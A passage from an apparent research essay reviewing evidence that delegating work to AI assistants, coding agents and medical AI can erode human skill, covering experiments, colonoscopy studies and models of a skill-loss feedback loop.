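Engineers have always taken over code from colleagues who left or moved to another team, but those colleagues usually understood the code at some point and might still answer a question about it. If an agent wrote the code and the user accepted it unread, perhaps no person has ever understood it. Some programmers now work this way on purpose. In vibe coding, as Michels and colleagues define it, the developer describes what the program should do and checks the result by running it rather than by reading the code.

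### Giving up sooner without AI

Taking over from an AI also requires persistence. The first explanation of a fault is often wrong, and someone used to getting answers in seconds may be less willing to look for another. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The tasks were fractions and reading comprehension, not programming.

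In each experiment, half the participants had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 for most of the problems. In the fractions experiments, the researchers gave the assistant the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor answering wrongly affected their pay.

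| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI for the answers. The comparison group therefore lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available and based exclusions on that result. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore fairly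 good evidence that people do worse immediately after losing AI, but less consistent evidence that they give up sooner.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. As in the Trio experiment, people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Both had worked without AI, so the assistant can't explain the difference between them. People who chose not to use the assistant were probably more able or more motivated, even though all three parts of the AI group had similar scores on the first test, which had only three easy questions. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked only for hints.

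Several things could explain the overall drop. People in the comparison group had just practised on about a dozen similar problems that many AI users had barely thought about. The AI users may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant, or unprepared for how hard the problems would seem without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a day.

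An engineer whose shop is losing orders has far more reason to keep going than someone paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems. The results may apply more to how she learns during routine work, when nothing depends on whether she works out a bug herself or hands it to the agent.

### Gains that vanish and gains that last

A trial at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, is often cited as evidence that skills gained with AI are only temporary. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science tasks outside their expertise. The tasks involved writing code to clean data, understanding statistics and predicting football results, and were too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone. One group received ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and a short training session in using it. The other learned to use Google and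 the websites programmers usually turn to for help. The study ran in spring 2024 and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026.

Among the 487 consultants who completed both assigned tasks, those with ChatGPT did much better. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, puts their advantage at 49 percentage points for coding, 20 for statistics and 18 for prediction. It also reported that the ChatGPT users coded about as well as professional data scientists, but the later version rejects that claim. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well.

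So the consultants' performance with AI was a poor predictor of what they could do alone. But the trial doesn't show that AI prevented them from learning, because the comparison group did no better on the final questions, unlike the one in the Trio experiment. Perhaps neither group learned much. According to BCG (2024), consultants who had done the coding task were no better at the coding question afterwards than those who hadn't, and nobody had told them to expect a test. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics, and a 90-minute task so far beyond their skills may not have taught them anything. Five short questions could also miss a modest difference.

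One change did outlast the session. The researchers asked people how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems. On four that it couldn't solve, those who had used it rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. People who overrate an assistant have less reason to check its work, so they could be slower to notice a failure even if they have lost no skill.

The best evidence on the other side comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied support staff who answered technical questions by chat, with an AI system suggesting replies they could use, edit or ignore. The system raised the number of problems they resolved by about 15%. During occasional outages, workers who had been using the system still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and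 for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

The people who followed the AI most seem to have learned from it. If they had only relied on it, they should have struggled most during the outages, and they didn't. The outages are also a more realistic test than a quiz, because people were doing their normal jobs and had used the system for weeks or months. But handling routine chats quickly doesn't show that someone can solve an unusual problem, and the researchers couldn't choose when the system failed or which customers were waiting.

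The support staff had learning advantages that many users of coding agents lack. Similar questions kept coming up, so a good answer to one helped with the next. They also had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, and they still handled the conversation with the customer themselves. In effect, the system showed them examples of good work in a job they were still doing. An agent that fixes a bug while its user is away also produces an example, but the user may never look at it, and the next bug may be quite different.

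How an assistant helps may also matter. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high-school students did worse at mathematics on their own after practising with GPT-4, while a version designed to guide them did less harm.

### What happens over months at work

Apart from the customer-service study, all these experiments measured a few hours of work at most. Missing one lesson about Trio doesn't matter much, since an experienced programmer could probably catch up in an evening. It would matter if she kept delegating tasks and never went back to learn what she had missed. But she might instead learn whatever she turned out to need.

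Models have also improved since GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Current coding agents can work for hours on tasks that those models could not do at all. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because users are even less involved in the work. The low comprehension scores of the students who used an agent are consistent with this, though that experiment tested knowledge of one program, not a skill they could use elsewhere.

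Researchers know even less about how coding assistants affect the skills that experienced engineers already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the evidence of skill loss in software engineering as limited to data from industry tools and self-reports, and says causal evidence is still to come. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 95 professional engineers completed two questionnaires six months apart, a longer follow-up than in any of the experiments. The study asked how they thought AI had changed their work and productivity, but didn't test what they could do without it.

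*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) notes that most studies look at productivity or teamwork, and few at how junior engineers build expertise inside real companies. In one recent study it cites, junior developers swung between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it, and company policy shaped how they worked with agents more than their own preferences did. Participants in the experiments could use their assistant however they liked, but a junior with a deadline and a manager who expects her to use AI may not feel free to spend an extra half hour asking it why the code works.

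Employers may also decide that some of these skills are no longer worth learning. In a South Korean survey cited in the same paper, software experts said that employers now look more for creative problem-solving, skill with AI and an understanding of the business than for technical coding skills. Losing a skill doesn't matter if people will never use it again, but the shop still expects its engineer to step in when the agent fails. She would then need to find errors, the skill that showed the widest gap in the Trio experiment.

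## Whether experienced professionals get worse after AI arrives

The coding experiments tested people on material that was new to them, so they can't show whether AI erodes skills that experts already have. The aviation studies tested experts, but most didn't measure the experts' skills before they relied on automation. Colonoscopy clinics record what their doctors find, so their records can show how doctors performed before they used AI.

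### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, though finding a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise the rate.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It was part of a trial in which the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded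 the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Procedures | Number | At least one adenoma found |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% (226) |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% (145) |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% (186) |

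The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) per procedure as before, and they found eight cancers compared with six before, though these numbers are too small to rule out a change. The fall was concentrated among the five female doctors, who went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The overall result therefore depends heavily on five people, and nobody has explained why they differed from the rest.

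If the fall is real, it also affects how to interpret earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated AI's benefit because AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI.

### What else could explain the fall?

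Detection may have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas rather than because of AI. If so, the fall should shrink once researchers account for differences between the patients. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60 and 36% of older ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, and the fall remained. However, the reason for the visit was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remain.

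**A heavier workload.** The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. If so, they would also have done worse on AI days, which fits the 25.3% detection rate on those days. They would probably also have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on inspection time.

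Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic procedures, so some of the extra procedures presumably replaced screening, and the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures did. But the suspension makes the first explanation more plausible, because patients who had been waiting may have differed from those the centres saw in the autumn.

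**Which cases doctors did without AI.** Zhou also points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether every patient in the later group without AI was randomly assigned to it. If staff had steered patients who were likely to have adenomas towards AI days, the rate without AI would have fallen and the rate with AI would have risen, but the combined rate would have stayed the same. Doctors found adenomas in 24.0% of all 1,382 later procedures, still more than four points below the earlier rate, so steering could explain only part of the fall.

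The study compares one autumn with one winter, so any other change at the centres around December could have affected the result. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit such changes, and argue that the skills of doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in that time, but this argument also weakens their own conclusion. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether the doctors had only changed their habits.

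**Less effort.** The doctors also kept practising without AI. They did 648 colonoscopies without it in the later period, compared with 795 before, and the later count excludes any among the first 100 at each centre. A drop of less than a fifth seems far too small to cause skill decay.

The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the system pointing things out. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They suggest that AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes effort better than ability. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest that doctors may be looking for the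 AI's markings instead of polyps.

In a letter that appeared beside theirs, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (it shares the study's title), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Doctors might, for example, take more care to expose the whole bowel lining. If that happened, some other part of the examination should have improved, but the study didn't measure any of the parts they mention.

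In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials that control for changes over time. That seems right. The fall in detection is probably more than chance, but a change in patients and a drop in effort are more plausible causes than the loss of a skill built up over decades.

### A trial in Norway and a longer study in Japan

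*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. The trial measured the share of the 5,013 procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

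| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after using the AI as before, with three getting worse and three getting better. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but their detection rate afterwards was not significantly different from where it started, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. By then these doctors had gained well over a year of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

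Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians knew it had been removed. That knowledge would give doctors who had only been making less effort a reason to search carefully again, so the Norwegian result fits reduced effort better than lost skill. A brief loss of skill could still have gone unnoticed, because the figures are averages over the whole final phase and the doctors were practising throughout it.

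The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two, which overlaps with the Polish range. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to these small polyps. AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and if the experienced doctors never came to rely on AI, removing it would have had little effect on them.

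The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors kept switching between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving without it, and the others showed no significant change.

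If switching between working with and without AI makes doctors careless, it should have done so in Japan as well. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who worked entirely without AI. An otherwise enthusiastic editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

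The patients may not have been as well matched as they seemed, either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the evidence on skill. If the patients examined without AI were sicker, the detection rate without AI may partly reflect their health rather than the doctors' skill.

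In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) wrote that the Polish study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". Her article came out two weeks after the Norwegian trial but doesn't mention it. Mori told her that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. Sánchez (2026) is more careful in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

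### Accountants who lost their software

Three months is a short time to lose a skill. Evidence from a Finnish IT services company covers a much longer period, but the software was conventional automation and nobody measured the accountants' skills.

The software tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. It calculated how much value each asset lost each year and filled in the tax forms. This is hard to do by hand in Finland, because a company can treat the same asset differently in its accounts and its tax return, and someone has to track the differences. In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

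Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, found that the accountants now often did not know how to calculate or report these amounts. They had not known that the differences between the accounts and the tax return had to be allocated to the right assets, so they couldn't tell the managers choosing the new system that this step was needed. Nobody did the allocations for two years, and the problem surfaced only when the balance sheet didn't add up. The first step of a takeover is noticing that a task needs doing, and the accountants couldn't do that because they had never known this task existed.

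They recovered by studying the rules, copying the old system's forms into spreadsheets and comparing their own calculations with its past results. They also wrote manuals together, took courses and paid the software's maker for help with the hardest cases.

Reduced effort can't easily explain these difficulties, because the accountants were responsible for the tax reports and were working hard to get them right, yet couldn't. But the evidence for lost skill comes from only three interviewees who had used both systems, two accountants and their manager. One accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived and had forgotten how. The other had never learned how, so she hadn't lost the skill. The new system would also have made the work harder for anyone, and without a test from before the software arrived, nobody can tell how much skill the first accountant lost.

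*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer account of the same company based on 25 interviews, describes how the loss happened. (It says the accountants had used the software for seven years, while the earlier paper says more than a decade.) The software made so few mistakes that the accountants stopped checking its reports and rarely opened the feature that explained its reasoning. One recalled not paying attention during training on new tax rules because the software would apply them anyway. The colleague whose job was to keep everyone's knowledge up to date left soon after the switch.

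In this account, professionals first put in less effort, which then causes their skills to decay. The Polish doctors may have been at the start of this process, when paying attention again would be enough to restore their performance. That is speculation, since nobody has followed the same professionals from reduced effort to skill decay.

### How to tell lost skill from reduced effort

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. This design would address most of the rival explanations, but it works best when the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins, and a lost skill might not return that quickly.

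A better test of skill decay would randomly assign the doctors themselves to work with or without AI. Everyone would first work without it for a few months. Half would then use it for nearly every procedure for at least a year, while the other half continued without it. Finally, the researchers would switch the AI off and test both groups in several ways.

| Test of the doctors who used AI | If they are making less effort | If they have lost skill |
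| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ordinary procedures on a day without AI | They find less, and spend less time or move their eyes less while looking | They find less even when they search for as long and as widely as the others |
| Recorded examinations, with a reward for each growth they spot | They do as well as the others | They still do worse |
| The first weeks after the AI has gone for good | They recover almost at once | They recover gradually, with practice |

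The recordings matter most because every doctor would see the same growths and have a reason to try. But recordings can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, so the researchers would need the real procedures too. They would need at least 800 procedures in each group to detect a drop as large as the Polish one, and about four times as many to detect a drop half that size. The true numbers would be higher because procedures by the same doctor tend to be similar.

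An employer could test software engineers in much the same way. It could plant faults in a copy of the payment service and ask engineers to find them with the agent switched off, sometimes as routine work and sometimes for a reward. Engineers who succeeded only when offered a reward would still have the skill. Those who failed both times might have lost it, but the employer could tell only if it had given them a similar test before introducing the agent.

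## Why free choice of level can wear skills down

Suppose the engineer takes her employer's test and can't find the planted faults, even for a reward. She never decided to give up that skill. But on most days since January she had a bug to fix, and each time she sensibly handed it to the agent, which could fix it in ten minutes while she needed an hour.

Letting users choose the autonomy level can create a loop that erodes their skills. A user picks the level by immediate results, so she delegates whatever the agent does faster or better than she does. Delegating reduces her practice, and her skill falls as a result. The agent then looks even better by comparison, so she delegates more. The loop continues only if all four steps hold, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

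### Does each step hold?

People who delegate a task to an AI nearly always get less practice at it. The exceptions are those who study the AI's output, as the customer-service staff seem to have done, and those who spend the time they save on similar work.

There is good evidence that people lose skill when they stop doing a task altogether, but the evidence is weaker for professionals who still do part of it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains while the specialists' judgement gradually dulled. The researchers called this "intuition rust".

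The other two steps concern how people choose. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what people do when they can take as much help as they like and know that taking it means less practice. They gave 216 chess-club members a 12-week online training programme. About half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Everyone had an AI tutor that gave tips at key moments. One randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help at any time.

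Players with a button to request AI help improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Those with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They knew the drawback. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," according to Knowledge at Wharton. It also reports that the gap between the groups remained weeks after the training ended.

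This is the most direct evidence that free choice can do harm, because both groups had AI and only one had the button. The programme was meant for learning, so these players had more reason to avoid using the button than someone with a deadline. Some of the gap may come from less practice, since the players with the button completed 24% fewer games. Many said that pressing it made the training less rewarding.

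The trial fits the last step of the loop less well. Players with the button still got better at chess, so falling skill can't explain why they asked for more and more help. Habit or convenience seems more likely. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found something similar within a single session. They had some people use AI for two simple tasks and others work alone, then let everyone choose. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Skills don't decay in a few minutes, so delegation can grow without skill loss.

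Older research on automation offers some support for the last step. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which *Understanding Is Key* reviews, people tended to work by hand when they trusted themselves more than the automation. When they could no longer cope, they used the automation even though it was unreliable. If the engineer's confidence falls along with her skill, she would probably delegate more. But many people don't notice their skills slipping. An overconfident engineer might delegate no more than before and be more shocked in June.

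Nobody has yet observed the whole loop in the same people. Researchers would need to record how much each person delegates over many months and regularly test how well they perform unassisted. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) proposes combining data in this way.

### How people misjudge what AI does for them

Someone who chooses by immediate results can still choose badly if she is wrong about those results. Yu and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,691 people on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could have been chance, and on the easier versions it made them about 10 seconds slower. They judged their own unaided speed quite accurately but underestimated how long the tasks would take with AI, because they forgot the time it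 takes to write a prompt and read the answer.

People also used AI 47% of the time, while others asked about the same tasks expected to use it only 33% of the time. But these were chat tasks that took under five minutes, and typing a question can take longer than answering it without AI. The time saved is much clearer when an agent works alone for an hour.

The best-known evidence about programmers comes from a trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers forecast that AI would make them 24% faster, and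 afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. With AI, they actually took 19% longer, according to the review of earlier work in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026).

The slowdown appears to be over. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once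 struggled to say how long each task took.

One small trial from 2025 still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI makes them faster or slower, even on familiar work they have just finished, though developers who feel faster with today's agents are probably right. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't show that they have lost skill. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, a walk that people can usually still manage.

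The engineer could be right about the time she saves and still misjudge what she is learning. PsyPost reports that the high-school students who did worse at mathematics after practising with GPT-4 thought they had learned as much as their classmates. Good output can mislead an employer too, as in the consultants' trial, and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same with logic puzzles. Burelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people with a more guided version. Nothing at that stage would have warned either group, but when they had to maintain the software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the guided group.

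AI developers can also be misled by immediate results. If they tune a model on which answers users prefer, they will tend to reward it for saving users effort. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that these preferences are little evidence of whether users' own abilities are growing or shrinking.

### A simple model of practice and skill

A small model helps to show how far skill could fall. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Let S be the engineer's skill at finding faults, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as anyone could be), and let p be the share of the work she does by hand. Each week, practice adds g × p × (1 − S) to her skill, so she learns fastest when she has most to learn. Disuse takes away d × (1 − p) × S. Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

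S = gp / (gp + d(1 − p)).

If g = 0.10 and d = 0.02, skill builds five times as fast as it fades. Her skill then settles at 0.83 if she does half the work by hand, and at 0.36 if she does a tenth. If she needs at least 0.6 to handle a failure like the one in June, she has to keep doing about 23% of the work herself.

The decline takes a while. If she cuts her share from half to a tenth in January, she is still at about 0.60 after 24 weeks, only just good enough and on her way to 0.36. Someone who starts at 0.7 and delegates everything drops below 0.6 in eight weeks. With these numbers, an engineer at 0.36 who went back to doing everything by hand would reach 0.6 in five weeks, which is fairly quick but too slow to help much on the day the shop starts losing orders.

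So far the engineer has picked her share of the work once and stuck to it, so her skill falls to a lower level and stays there. The loop begins when she adjusts her share in response to results.

### What the published models add

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse that case. With fixed delegation, their formula for where skill settles is the same as the one above. They then let delegation rise whenever the AI performs better than the person and fall whenever it performs worse. Intermediate levels are then no longer stable, and over time people become either fully skilled and work alone, or lose all their skill and delegate everything. Two people who start out almost alike can end up at opposite extremes.

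The tipping point depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the agent works as well as a person with a skill of 0.7. At the invented rates above, an engineer with the same skill could maintain it by doing about 32% of the work herself, but with slightly less practice her skill would start to decline. If the agent and the engineer were both at 0.9, she would have to do about 64% of the work herself to maintain that skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI always enlarges the range of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome. Overrating the AI has the same effect in their model, which is why the evidence on misjudgement matters.

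They also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. A sceptic could object to relying on this result for software, because it assumes that people who keep practising eventually overtake the AI. An engineer may never become as good as her agent at fixing routine bugs, however much she practises. In that case, using the agent would make her perform worse only when the agent fails.

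Caosun and Aral are more reassuring about free choice. In their model, a worker choosing how much to use AI foresees the loss of skill and weighs it against the gain. She may still end up less productive than she was before AI, but only if she valued the early gains more than the later loss. Over her whole career she is never worse off, since she could always have chosen not to use AI. The two models differ mainly because Huang and Vishnoi assume that users look only at current performance, while Caosun and Aral assume that they look ahead. The chess players fall somewhere between, because they foresaw the harm and pressed the button anyway.

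Choices also spread from person to person. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy more successful colleagues. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than an expert's unaided work, whose value the model sets at 1. But once they have all lost their skill, they return to working alone only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 0.32, because the first people to go back initially do poor work and few colleagues copy them. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. Temporarily low AI prices can therefore leave a whole profession dependent on AI after prices go back up.

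How much skill people lose depends heavily on how fast it fades compared with how fast it builds, and modellers make different assumptions about the two rates. Caosun and Aral set them equal, as Lambiotte does in most of his analysis. In Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, skill fades twice as fast as it builds.

| Share of work done by hand | Skill fades a fifth as fast as it builds | Equally fast | Twice as fast |
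| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 23% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Whether an engineer who does half the work by hand stays skilled or loses much of their skill depends on which column's rates apply. Nobody has measured these rates for software engineers, so the models can show that the loop is plausible but not that it is happening to anyone.

### Who bears the cost of lost practice

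Even a user who looks ahead may practise too little if someone else bears the losses from failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each week there is a 1% chance of a failure that adds 500 hours of work unless someone takes over successfully, and that regular practice raises the engineer's chance of success from 30% to 80%. Practice then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 500 hours, or 2.5 hours a week on average. If it takes two hours a week, it is worth doing.

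But most of the loss falls on the shop and its customers. If the engineer bears a fifth of it, practice saves her half an hour a week on average and takes two hours, so she skips it. Experience is unlikely to change her mind, because at these odds she has a 59% chance of going a full year without a failure. If the agent improves and failures become ten times rarer, the same practice would save everyone combined only 15 minutes a week.

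Her employer has more reason to want her to practise, but doesn't get the full benefit either. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that keeps workers involved partly so that they can step in when AI fails. Workers can take their skill to another employer, which usually weakens the firm's reason to invest in it. The effect can reverse if workers care enough about learning, because a firm that can't offer higher pay can attract them with work that builds skill. In that case, the firm may give the most practice to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, and the least skilled lose out.

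Letting the employer choose the level could make things worse. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker planning a ten-year career would use AI at an intensity of 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1. A manager who expects to stay for three years sets it at 0.26, and the worker's skill settles at 75% of her potential instead of 86%. The manager gets the extra output and leaves before the lost skill matters. The worker and the employer each have a reason to ignore losses that fall on the other. This example counts the value of skill to the worker's career, whereas the calculation about the shop counts the damage from failures.

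Managers can't rely on output figures to correct this. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on Caosun and Aral's work, notes that AI raises output in the short run whether or not it does harm in the long run.

### Replies to the argument

People can value learning for its own sake, or because they want to be able to change jobs. Caosun and Aral expect a software engineer in a city with many employers to put up more resistance than one in a company town to work that erodes her coding ability. The chess trial partly supports this reply. The most motivated players, who already spent more hours a week on chess, lost much less from having the button, but still lost something. Being a stronger player did not protect against the loss. In theory, too, foresight may not be enough to prevent skill loss. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model cases in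 which more AI assistance lowers long-run productivity because people put in less effort and so build less skill. They report that most of their findings hold even when people look ahead.

Another reply is that supervising an agent is itself a skill. The engineer who delegates regularly describes problems, judges proposed fixes and notices when the agent is stuck, so she probably gets better at all three. The model above leaves this out because S covers only one skill.

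The loop could even reverse if an agent is much more useful to a skilled engineer than to an unskilled one. An engineer who loses skill would then get less out of the agent, delegate less, and regain skill through practice. Caosun and Aral find this effect when AI amplifies skill strongly enough. Huang and Vishnoi also tried a version in which the AI's performance depends on the user's skill, and the two extreme outcomes remained. But in their version, a person who is better than the AI never gains anything by using it, so it doesn't test the case of an agent that helps skilled engineers more.

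It is not yet clear which version fits coding agents. Caosun and Aral cite Sarkar (2026), who found that experienced developers accept more of an agent's suggestions than inexperienced ones and get results closer to what they wanted. That suggests skilled developers still get more out of agents, but this protection against skill loss weakens as agents can do more without guidance. Supervision also exercises some takeover skills more than others. Reading the agent's fixes may keep an engineer good at judging repairs, but gives her little practice at finding faults the agent missed.

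Finally, people are right to drop some skills. *Brainrot* (2026) warns about deskilling in general but acknowledges that adults who already understand arithmetic lose little by using a calculator. Caosun and Aral count data entry and routine correspondence among the jobs where full automation leaves workers better off. If a colleague or a second system can take over from the agent, or if failures do little harm, the engineer may be right to let her own skill go. But the loop can wear down takeover skills whether or not they are still worth keeping. A user who goes only by immediate results will drop a skill the shop will need in June as readily as one nobody needs any more, because she misses neither on an ordinary day.

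## Designs that keep skills in use and leave users a choice

Designers can interrupt this loop and still let people choose the autonomy level. They can require some practice by hand, have the system check that its user is paying attention, have the user and the system share the work, or build an assistant that teaches. They can also reserve the highest levels for agents or users that have passed a test. These designs address different failures, and most take some of the user's time or freedom.

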